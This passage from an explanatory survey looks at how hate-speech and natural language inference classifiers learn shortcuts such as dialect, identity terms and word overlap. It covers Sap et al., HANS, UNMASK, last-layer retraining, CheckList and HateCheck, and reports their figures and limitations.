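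Sap and colleagues next trained a neural network, of a kind older than BERT, on each dataset. Among test tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first network flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, and 9.0% of those in what the detector classes as White-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have thought it worked better for speakers of the dialect. Accuracy was probably higher because annotators had labelled most of the African American English tweets offensive, so wrongly flagging the rest lowered accuracy only slightly.

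The pattern carried over to tweets from other sources. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the network rated those in African American English 38.7% likely to be offensive on average, against 18.5% for those in White-aligned English. For tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for White authors. The second comparison is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the dialect detector. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber also found higher rates of predicted abuse for African American English with classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

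For *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues ran the detector on web pages and asked three native speakers of the dialect to check a sample. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the detector gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The detector was designed for tweets and may work better on them, but some of the correlation that Sap and colleagues measured could come from topics and names.

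Some of it could also come from sampling. A harmless tweet in African American English entered the first dataset only if it contained a HateBase term, so the collection may hold an unusually high share of offensive tweets in the dialect. To separate the effect of labelling from that of sampling, Sap and colleagues gave the same 1,351 tweets, drawn from both datasets, to three separate groups of online workers. Five workers in each group judged each tweet. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third saw the tweet and the likely race of its author. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

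| What the workers saw | Could be offensive to anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered the workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly lowered their ratings of whether it offended them. Every group judged the same tweets, so sampling can't explain these differences, and at least part of the correlation arises in labelling.

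The experiment does not establish which labels are right. The extra instructions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so some workers may have followed that hint. Sap and colleagues add that workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that about 75% of the workers were White. The researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels, so we don't know how much the gap in false positives would have shrunk.

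The same problem is hard to look for in other datasets because their makers often do not say who the annotators were. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) describes this gap as persistent. Some makers correct for harsh annotators. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analyses, combines ten ratings of each comment into one scale and adjusts it for each annotator's severity. But an overall adjustment would not correct for an annotator who is harsh only towards one dialect.

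Many teams now use large language models as annotators. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model judged 20 short messages, written in both standard American English and African American English with the same content. Eighteen models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. Twenty pairs are a small sample, and Törnberg made the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, which may not be how people write. But because the messages were matched, the gap can't be explained by differences in content or in how messages were selected. Törnberg also warns that the usual check, comparing a model's labels with human ones on a small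 sample, is unlikely to reveal the bias. If the human annotators share it, the check could even make the model look accurate.

Part of the cause may be the text that developers use to pre-train these models. Deas and colleagues studied 12 such corpora and found that African American English made up as little as 0.007% of documents. They also tested 16 automatic filters for removing toxic or low-quality text, and most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American English. They then compared versions of C4, a widely used corpus, with and without filtering by a list of blocked words. By their counts, this filtering removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a dialect detector classed as African American English. The 37% figure is uncertain because the detector makes many mistakes on web pages. Deas and colleagues did not test how the missing text affects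 a model's labels.

### Examples written to order

Researchers can pay people to write texts instead of collecting existing ones. This avoids the shortage of positive examples, but writers develop habits. The clearest evidence comes from natural language inference, a task unrelated to hate speech. A model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise means the hypothesis must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or must be false (contradiction). For example, if the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks while she talks to two men on a loading dock, "There are at least three people on a loading dock" is an entailment. The claim that she sells the sticks to provide for her family is neutral, and the claim that she is not taking money for them is a contradiction.

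Online workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, the dataset on which Gardner and colleagues tested single words. Each worker saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The labels describe how two sentences relate, so a classifier that never sees the premise should do little better than chance. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied kinds of text, it was right 52–54% of the time, compared with about 35%.

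The writers' wording often gave clues to the label. To write a contradiction quickly, they often added "no" or "nobody", or said that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral hypotheses often added a reason or a detail, so they tended to be longer. Counting punctuation marks as words, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which gave a statement that there were animals outdoors as an example of an entailment. "Animal" and "outdoors" both became strong signs of entailment.

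None of these examples has a wrong label. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the fault to the distribution of examples, which makes it hard to repair by deleting the worst ones. If developers removed every contradiction with the word "no", the word would remain in entailments and neutral pairs and become a cue for those labels. Similarly, deleting all hateful posts with an identity term would teach a classifier to treat the term as a sign that a post is harmless.

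Other natural language inference datasets also contain such cues. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study in which classifiers that saw only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. Recent work still finds the same cues in SNLI. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), for example, a model trained only on hypotheses associated "not", "nobody" and "never" with contradiction.

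Text written by language models contains even stronger cues than text written by people. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions that people had been given to write SNLI. BERT classifiers that saw only the hypotheses were 86–96% accurate on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs, usually to contradict the premise. A very simple classifier that used only ten words was more than 60% accurate on each of the model-written datasets.

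These models are old, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately did not filter their output, so a careful team with a current model might do better. But checking the labels would not have revealed the problem, because the two researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's in samples of 300 pairs. Similarly, if people or models wrote the training sentences for a hate-speech classifier and made the harmless ones longer or more polite, the classifier could learn length or politeness.

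*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, may be an exception. Two versions of Google's Gemma model had F1 scores of only 21–29% on its hypotheses alone, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple clues. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time can score that low whether or not there are clues. Training a classifier on some of the hypotheses and testing it on others, as Gururangan and colleagues did, would be a better test.

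### Which correlations are false?

A study of a corpus can show that a cue is available, but not that a given classifier uses it. Wiegand and colleagues came closer to showing use by running a classifier on new tweets about sport, but it was a simple one that relied mainly on word counts and had no pre-training. Gururangan and colleagues retrained three models that were more complex and took both sentences as input. The best was right on 93.4% of the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and on 72.7% of the others. This suggests that the model used the same cues as the hypothesis-only classifier, but the second group of examples may also be harder for other reasons. Stronger evidence requires changing the cue while leaving the rest of the text alone.

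Some correlations between a group's name and hate in the data are real, because people attack some groups more than others. In the random samples that Tonneau and colleagues collected, religious hatred made up 41% of hateful tweets from India, and most of it was aimed at Muslims. They found no religious hatred in the sample from Kenya, but that sample had only 31 hateful tweets. A fair sample of Indian tweets might therefore show a real association between "Muslim" and hate. Removing that association would make the data less representative of the platform, but keeping it might lead a classifier to flag harmless posts about Muslims.

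A random sample of posts that contain the cue can show how much of a correlation comes from the way a team collected its data. Wiegand and colleagues had such a sample for football, in which at most 5% of the tweets were abusive. They also report that almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" in another dataset were in abusive posts, although only 14.3% of all its posts were abusive. They give no figure for a random sample of posts with the word. That figure is very unlikely to be near 80%, but without it nobody can tell how much of the association comes from the way the dataset was collected.

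Even a random sample of tweets would not show whether toxicity differs by dialect, because someone still has to label the tweets. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. They acknowledge that testing this would require a deep understanding of what different communities consider profane or toxic.

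## Does the model use the cue? Experiments that edit the text

To find out whether a classifier uses a cue that its training data offer, researchers change the suspected cue in a text, keep the meaning that fixes the correct label, and compare the classifier's predictions before and after. Suppose a classifier gives "I am a gay man" an 80% chance of being toxic and "I am a tall man" a 10% chance. Both sentences are harmless and the other words are the same, so the choice of word must account for the 70 points. The effect of an edit is

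Δp = P(toxic | edited text) − P(toxic | original text)

Researchers average the change in the classifier's toxicity score over many counterfactual pairs. A negative average means that removing the cue lowers the score on average.

The average is evidence of a shortcut only if the edits don't change the correct label or anything else that affects the classifier's output. This is easy when editing one word in a short sentence, but harder in a long comment that mentions the same group repeatedly. Törnberg's dialect pairs followed this design. Other researchers instead keep the cue and change the meaning, so that a model relying on the cue will give the wrong answer.

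### Sentences that share words but not meaning

The best-known test of the second kind, HANS, is about natural language inference, not hate speech. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that models predicted entailment whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" does too.

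In the MultiNLI training data, the rule was right for 2,158 pairs with this kind of overlap and wrong for 261, an accuracy of 89%. Of the exceptions, 133 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could handle those with a second shortcut about negation and keep the first.

McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. Some templates tested the general overlap rule, and others tested two narrower versions of it. In one version, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise (“The doctor near the actor danced” is paired with “The actor danced”). In the other, it is a complete clause (“If the artist slept, the actor ran” is paired with “The artist slept”). For each version, the rule gave the right answer on half of the templates and the wrong answer on the other half. They used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in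 MultiNLI in the constructions they needed, so unfamiliar verbs are unlikely to explain a model's failure.

BERT was right on 84% of the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS, it was right on at least 95% of the pairs that fitted each version of the rule. On pairs that broke the rule, it scored 16% for general overlap, 4% for unbroken stretches and 16% for clauses, where guessing would give 50%. When the subject and object had simply swapped places, it got every pair wrong.

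The sentences were not too hard for people. Three linguists averaged 97%, and online workers averaged 76%, not counting the 105 of 200 who failed simple control questions. The workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes did not follow the overlap rule.

But every pair in HANS contains the cue, so the test can't show how BERT would have answered similar sentences without the overlap. BERT's answers match what the overlap rule predicts, but a model that answered "entailment" to any short, artificial-looking pair would score about the same.

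McCoy and colleagues also retrained the models with 30,000 additional pairs from the same templates, about 8% as many as in the original training set. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, rounded to the nearest point, and its MultiNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT could therefore learn the distinction, but the original data had not made it do so.

The improvement only partly carried over to new kinds of sentence. When the extra data included passive sentences only as non-entailments, BERT got every passive entailment wrong, and it made the opposite mistake when they appeared only as entailments, apparently because it had learned a new shortcut about passives. On another team's dataset of comparisons with overlapping words, accuracy on the pairs that broke the rule rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

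### From suspected cues to verified edits

HANS tests a rule that its designers had guessed in advance. In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava automated the guessing, then removed each cue to see whether the model depended on it. They applied the method to MultiNLI and to CivilComments-WILDS, which has about 269,000 training comments. CivilComments-WILDS is the version of CivilComments in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for how models handle data that differs from their training data.

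The first stage used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was already old by 2026. It read small batches of training examples without their labels and proposed patterns that might correlate with a label for superficial reasons. It had to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for any word on a list, so that a program could run it on the whole dataset. GPT-4o proposed 1,695 patterns for CivilComments. Merging duplicates and repairing or discarding faulty code left 223.

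The second stage kept only patterns that correlated with a label. The program tested each pattern on part of the data, correcting for the large number of tests, and then again on a separate part. To pass, a pattern had to raise the odds of the label by at least 50% in both tests. The ten patterns with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision went on to the next stage.

The third stage tested whether the model used the cues, starting with a quick check. If a classifier relies on a cue for toxicity, it should wrongly flag harmless comments with the cue more often than it flags comments without the cue. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The pattern's code confirmed that the cue was gone, and Qwen3-32B, a model from a different developer, judged the label of the new text without seeing the old one. Failed edits went back to GPT-4o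 with feedback. A cue counted as used if removing it lowered the predicted probability of its label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

In one edited MultiNLI example, the premise states that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The original hypothesis claims that neither may, because "no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The premise and hypothesis still contradict each other. The edit, which also removed the word "all" from the premise, eliminated four listed cues, including a negation in the hypothesis. The code accepted the edit because "cannot" was not on its list of negations, even though it is one. If BERT treats "cannot" like "no", such edits will lead us to underestimate its reliance on negation.

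Nine of the ten MultiNLI cues passed the test for BERT. Word overlap had the largest effects, with average drops of 11 to 15 points. The cue that failed was a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. It had the strongest statistical association with its label of the ten, and Ravuru and Srivastava use its failure to show that a model does not necessarily rely on a strong correlation in the data. That is true in principle, but this cue is a poor example because the test had only 27 usable pairs, and the average drop of 7.4 points was larger than the drops for two of the cues that passed. With more pairs, it might have passed too.

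### What removing cues did to toxicity scores

On CivilComments, all ten cues passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, a 2019 model with a similar design. The table gives the average drop in the predicted probability of toxicity, in percentage points, from one training run. Ravuru and Srivastava report that other runs gave consistent results.

| Cue removed | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" | 66.8 | 65.6 |
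| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | 52.1 | 51.0 |
| Terms related to racism or supremacy | 49.5 | 49.2 |
| Sexual-orientation terms | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | 48.5 | 47.8 |
| Social issues such as racism and sexism | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | 46.3 | 45.2 |
| Religious keywords | 43.0 | 42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 | 40.1 |
| Interjections | 24.3 | 28.4 |

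These effects are large. A drop of 43 points is enough to take a comment from a confident "toxic" to below the usual threshold of 50%. But Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the figures are upper limits on what each cue contributes on its own. When a comment contained several of the cues, GPT-4o removed them together, and each cue got credit for the whole drop. A comment that mentions race and religion and calls someone an idiot would count towards several rows.

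They also ran a stricter test, in which GPT-4o removed one cue and kept the others. With BERT, nine cues still passed this test. Interjections did not, despite the 24-point drop in the table, so most of that drop may have come from other text GPT-4o had removed. The identity cues therefore have some effect of their own, but it is probably smaller than the drops in the table.

The largest drop in the table may not reflect a shortcut, because calling someone an idiot is toxic under Jigsaw's own definition. One human reviewer checked 50 of the edited comments and found that 49 had kept their correct label. But the reviewer saw only five comments per cue and gave only yes-or-no judgements. If removing the worst insult leaves a comment toxic but milder, a lower score is reasonable.

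For hate speech, the same problem affects the identity terms. An attack on Muslims that no longer names them may still be toxic but is no longer hateful, so a hate-speech classifier's score should fall. To repeat the experiment with hate labels, researchers would have to replace one protected group with another, as HateCheck does, or edit only comments that were harmless to begin with.

Ravuru and Srivastava consider their results on sentiment a check on the method. They trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative on SST-2, which consists of short sentences, and IMDB, which has much longer reviews. The cues that survived the statistical stage were words such as "terrible" and "excellent". Five cues on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred often enough to test, and none passed. Removing them lowered the predicted probability by an average of only 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67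 on IMDB. The researchers had expected this, because sentiment words express what the label measures and are not a substitute for it.

The null result shows that the procedure doesn't confirm every cue that correlates with a label, but the explanation for it is less convincing. A sentiment classifier surely uses words like "terrible", and a word that expresses the label should matter more to a good classifier, not less. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so GPT-4o presumably expressed it in other words, which BERT classified equally well. In another experiment, the researchers erased the directions in BERT's internal representation that corresponded to the eight IMDB cues, and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. BERT evidently needed the information those words carry, but could get it from other words.

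The insults in CivilComments also express what the label measures, yet removing them lowered the score by about 67 points. Perhaps BERT depends on particular insults far more than on particular sentiment words. Or perhaps GPT-4o can easily rephrase "terrible" without losing the opinion, but can't remove "idiot" without making the comment more polite. In that case, some of the drops on CivilComments would reflect a change in meaning. The sentiment experiment used one model and a single training run, so it can't determine which explanation is right.

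A language model may also change other features of a comment when it removes a cue. GPT-4o might correct the spelling, shorten the sentences or soften the tone, and a toxicity classifier could react to any of these changes. Ravuru and Srivastava concede that their edits cannot keep everything else in a text the same. Checking the label with a second model does not solve this, because a more polite version can have the same label. One way to measure the effect would be to have GPT-4o rewrite the same comments in a similar way but leave the cue in place. Any drop on these rewrites could not be due to removing the cue.

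### Worst-group accuracy and last-layer retraining

The edits measure how much a model relies on a cue, but not how many mistakes result. To measure those mistakes, researchers using CivilComments-WILDS group the test comments by label and by the identity mentioned (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black or White). This gives 16 groups, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims. A comment that mentions several identities belongs to more than one group. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any of the 16 groups.

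Ravuru and Srivastava's ordinary BERT classified 92.6% of all test comments correctly, but only 59.0% in its worst group. *WILDS* had found a similar gap with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which scored 92.2% overall and 56.0% in its worst group.

BERT's worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians, of which it missed about 41%. This gap therefore reflects false negatives, unlike the "gay man" error, which is a false alarm. A classifier that simply treated religious words as signs of toxicity should have caught those comments more easily. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which also analyzes this dataset, explains that the identity markings record only that a comment refers to a group, so the toxicity in these comments may be aimed at someone other than Christians.

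In the last stage of UNMASK, the researchers tried to repair the classifier, and the method that did best on CivilComments was last-layer retraining, which *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced as Deep Feature Reweighting. A classifier's last layer combines the features from earlier layers into a score for each label. The paper found that image classifiers trained in the ordinary way learn features of both the object and the background, even when they rely too much on the background. Developers can therefore train a model on all their data, freeze everything except the last layer, and train a new last layer on a smaller dataset in which every group is equally common. The shortcut no longer predicts the label in that dataset, so training is less likely to give it weight.

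Someone normally has to mark the groups by hand. Ravuru and Srivastava instead used the code from the first stage. For each cue, they took equal numbers of toxic comments with the cue, toxic comments without it, and harmless comments with and without it, then pooled these four sets. Retraining BERT's last layer on the pool raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, averaged over three runs, and lowered overall accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. They compare the 71.8% with 70.1% for hand-marked groups, a figure they took from earlier work.

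The gain may come from the mix of labels in the pool rather than from breaking the link between the cues and the label. About half of the comments in the pool were toxic, a much larger share than in the full dataset. A last layer trained on them will be more likely to call any comment toxic, which could by itself improve results on the worst group, toxic comments that BERT had missed. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) found that balancing only the two labels, without group information, did nearly as well as balancing the groups on a version of CivilComments with four groups. Retraining on unbalanced data made the results worse. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that balancing labels or groups matched the best specialised methods on the usual tests.

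Ravuru and Srivastava also repeated the retraining with groups based on single words that correlated strongly with toxicity, which gives an idea of how much the choice of cues mattered. The top ten words were all insults and included no identity terms. When the candidate words also had to pass the statistical filter, worst-group accuracy reached 68.2%. So about 9 of the 13 points gained did not require GPT-4o's cues and could be due to balanced labels. The remaining 3.7 points are better evidence that identity cues matter. Retraining on a random sample with balanced labels would be a more direct comparison.

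A second repair method, product-of-experts training, shows why worst-group accuracy can mislead. During training, a small model that sees only the cues contributes to each prediction, so the main model gains little by learning what the cues already predict. This raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 66.0%. But mean accuracy across the 16 groups went from 77.7% to 77.6%, so losses in some groups offset the gains in others.

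The cues also affected which kind of error the model made. The UNMASK version was up to 6.1 points more accurate on harmless comments than the average of three product-of-experts models that found cues by simpler methods, but up to 5.9 points less accurate on toxic comments. Both differences held for comments about all eight identities. Ravuru and Srivastava interpret this as a weaker association between identity and toxicity, which reduces false alarms but lets more abuse through. Raising the threshold for labeling a comment toxic would shift errors in the same direction, so the UNMASK version is not yet a fix.

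Last-layer retraining failed on natural language inference, where it lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by 3.4 points without a compensating gain on HANS. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, calculated over six combinations of label and negation, fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the cues for inference are spread over three labels in a way that a new last layer can't correct. The necessary information may also never have reached the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer, and they improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests by using features from all layers. A hate-speech classifier could have either problem, so success on CivilComments doesn't show that the method will work on a different dataset.

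### BERT and RoBERTa

RoBERTa relied less than BERT on the shortcuts in the inference data. It scored 74.5% on HANS, while BERT scored 52.4%. Always answering "entailment" would score 50%. On the pairs that broke the general overlap rule, RoBERTa scored 80.5% and BERT scored 9.5%. RoBERTa was still wrong on most of the pairs that broke the two narrower rules. In the edit experiments, three cues for contradiction that affected BERT had no significant effect on RoBERTa.

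On CivilComments the order reversed. Worst-group accuracy with ordinary training was 55.7% for RoBERTa and 59.0% for BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that models with stronger pre-training may also absorb shortcuts about demographic groups more deeply. Their edits offer little support for this, since removing each of the six cues that contained identity terms lowered RoBERTa's scores slightly less than BERT's. If the worst group for RoBERTa is again a set of toxic comments, its lower accuracy may only mean that RoBERTa predicted toxicity less often than BERT did.

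The comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training data. RoBERTa's developers trained it on more text than BERT, but they also trained it for longer, dropped one of BERT's two pre-training tasks and changed how the model splits text into pieces. Ravuru and Srivastava then fine-tuned the two models on MultiNLI with different settings, including batches of 1,024 examples for BERT and 450 for RoBERTa. Any of these differences could affect which cues a model uses. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT did somewhat better on HANS than three older models, but they could not tell whether this was due to its design or to the much larger amount of text used to train it.

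A controlled test would train copies of one model on different collections of text, keep all other settings the same, and repeat each run with several random seeds. The repeats matter because HANS scores vary widely between runs. Three runs of BERT with product-of-experts training, for instance, scored 51%, 75% and 37% on the pairs that broke the general overlap rule.

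## Checklists as tests: CheckList, HateCheck and later results

Researchers who edit texts to test for a cue must first suspect that cue. Researchers who build a checklist start instead by deciding how a good classifier should treat particular kinds of text. They then write short examples of each kind and count how many the classifier gets wrong. They don't need the training data or access to the model's internals, so they can also test commercial services.

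Software engineers have long tested programs this way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the practice to language models with CheckList, a method and a software tool for writing tests.

### Three types of test

CheckList organises tests in a table. The rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names, typing errors or the order of events, and the columns are three types of test. Testers try to fill as many cells as they can. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to three tasks, including sentiment analysis, in which a model decides whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

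A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels. To test negation, Ribeiro and colleagues filled a template with every combination of words from several lists, producing sentences like "I didn't love the food." Google's commercial sentiment service got 76.4% of them wrong.

An invariance test changes something that should not matter and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Replacing one place name with another in tweets about airlines changed the Google service's prediction 20.8% of the time.

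A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the score in a known direction. For example, adding a phrase like "You are lame." to a tweet to an airline should not make the score more positive. For 34.6% of the tweets, the Google service's score rose by more than 0.1. Invariance and directional tests compare two predictions, so testers can run them on real, unlabelled posts.

Results from November 2019 show why a held-out test may not be enough, even on the right kind of text. A BERT model trained on film reviews was right on 91.5% of the held-out sentences that contained a negation, but wrong on 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The reviews presumably contained enough other clues that BERT rarely needed to understand the negation.

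The same BERT model always rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as negative if they contained "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and as positive if they contained "Asian" or "straight". The commercial services rated all such sentences neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that passing this very simple test does not show that the services are fair.

### Does CheckList help people find faults?

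Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment service. The team already tested its model on public datasets and on its own test sets for problems such as negation, and had fixed many faults that customers reported. Using CheckList, the team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many faults it had not known about. One new test used hashtags such as "#IHateYou".

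Unlike that session, a second study had a comparison group. Eighteen people with experience in language processing had two hours to test a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked without help, six received CheckList's list of capabilities, and six received both the list and the tool for making templates. The table gives averages per person. A serious fault is one the participant rated at least 3 out of 5, meaning it was worth fixing.

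| Help | Tests written | Cases per test | Serious faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

The list accounted for most of the improvement. Templates multiplied the number of test cases but helped each person find, on average, less than one more serious fault. The groups were small and participants rated the faults they had found, although a person who had written none of the tests gave nearly the same ratings overall. The two studies support using CheckList to find faults, but neither measured whether repairing those faults made a model better on new data.

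### Building HateCheck

Röttger and colleagues created HateCheck by applying this method to hate speech. They interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. Few interviewees had a technical background, but most had been targets of online hate. The researchers asked what kinds of content they had seen moderation systems get wrong, and several described systems flagging counter-speech that quotes a hateful post to criticise it.

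The interviews and earlier research produced a list of 59 behaviours to test. The team dropped behaviours that involved images, other languages or the rest of a conversation, and those with no agreed label, such as humour. That left 29 functional tests. Eighteen contain hate, expressed through threats, slurs, questions or deliberate misspellings, for example. The other 11 contain contrastive non-hate, which is harmless text that shares words or form with hateful text. The team wrote each harmless case by slightly changing a hateful one, so "I hate immigrants" became "I love immigrants".

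Most HateCheck cases came from templates such as "I hate [group]", filled in for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The team produced 3,495 cases from 460 templates and wrote another 406 individually. A typical case is about nine words long. In CheckList's terms, all 29 tests are minimum functionality tests. The seven versions of a template can also serve as an invariance test, because replacing one protected group with another should not change the label.

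Five trained annotators labelled each of the 3,901 cases, and at least four agreed with the intended label on all but 22. The team removed those 22 and every other case from the same templates, 173 in total. The final suite has 3,728 cases, of which 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 are not.

### Early results

Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. They trained one BERT model on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected with HateBase terms and published in 2017, and the other on about 100,000 tweets from a dataset by Founta and colleagues. They tested Perspective in December 2020, using its score for attacks on identity, and SiftNinja in January 2021. The table gives the percentage of cases each system classified correctly.

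| Test | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hatred: "I hate [group]" | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Slurs used as abuse | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Non-hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Hate with swearing | Hateful | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Swearing without hate | Non-hateful | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
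| Neutral: "I live with two [group]" | Non-hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Praise: "I love [group]" | Non-hateful | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate: "No [group] deserves to die" | Non-hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Non-hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Hate with spaces inside words | Hateful | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| All hateful cases | Hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
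| All non-hateful cases | Non-hateful | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

A score on one test means little without the score on its counterpart. The BERT model trained on the Davidson data caught 88.6% of explicit hatred, but it also flagged 79% of neutral statements about the same groups. This suggests it treated the name of a group as a strong sign of hate. It did well on both hateful and non-hateful swearing, so it did not treat swearing the same way. This may be because tweets that were offensive but not hateful counted as non-hateful in its training data.

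Perspective classified 84.1% of the neutral statements as non-hateful, so it was not simply flagging identity terms. But it flagged 128 of the 133 negated hate cases. Its flags apparently depended on a group's name appearing with a phrase like "deserves to die", regardless of the "no" that reversed the meaning. A test with only neutral statements would have missed this shortcut, which is more complicated than relying on a single word.

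SiftNinja passed most of the non-hate tests because it flagged so little. A program that never flagged anything would score 100% on all 11 of them. SiftNinja caught only 9% of the hateful cases and flagged 13.4% of the harmless ones, mostly slurs and counter-speech, so its balanced accuracy was 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

A model's average score on a test can also hide rules it applies to particular words. On reclaimed slurs, the Davidson model was right about all 15 uses of one slur and wrong about all 47 uses of three others. Its overall score of 39.5% on that test is therefore a poor measure of how well it recognized reclaimed slurs.

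The same model's accuracy varied widely by group. On 421 cases per group that differed only in the group named, it was right 34.9% of the time for women and 69–74% of the time for the other groups. Only 96 of the 421 cases are harmless, so it must have missed more than half of the hateful statements about women. Perspective was right about 80% of the time for every group, but flagging every case would have been right 77% of the time.

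HateCheck cannot show where a weakness comes from. A model might fail on negation because its training data had few negated examples or because it can't represent negation well. Röttger and colleagues point out that their two BERT models had the same design but scored differently (20.6% and 58.7% on neutral statements, for example), which suggests the training data mattered. They propose adding training examples that resemble the failed cases, but warn that these could introduce new biases.

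### What a keyword rule would score

A rule that flags every text containing an identity term or a slur, and no others, would catch all 2,563 hateful cases in HateCheck if its word list were complete enough, misspellings included. It would also wrongly flag 873 of the 1,165 non-hateful cases. It would clear the other 292 because they contain neither an identity term nor a slur. Of these, 100 contain ordinary swearing, 65 insult objects, 65 insult individuals and 62 attack groups that are not protected under HateCheck's definition of hate speech, such as artists.

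accuracy = (2,563 + 292) / 3,728 = 76.6%

balanced accuracy = (2,563/2,563 + 292/1,165) / 2 = (100% + 25.1%) / 2 ≈ 62.5%

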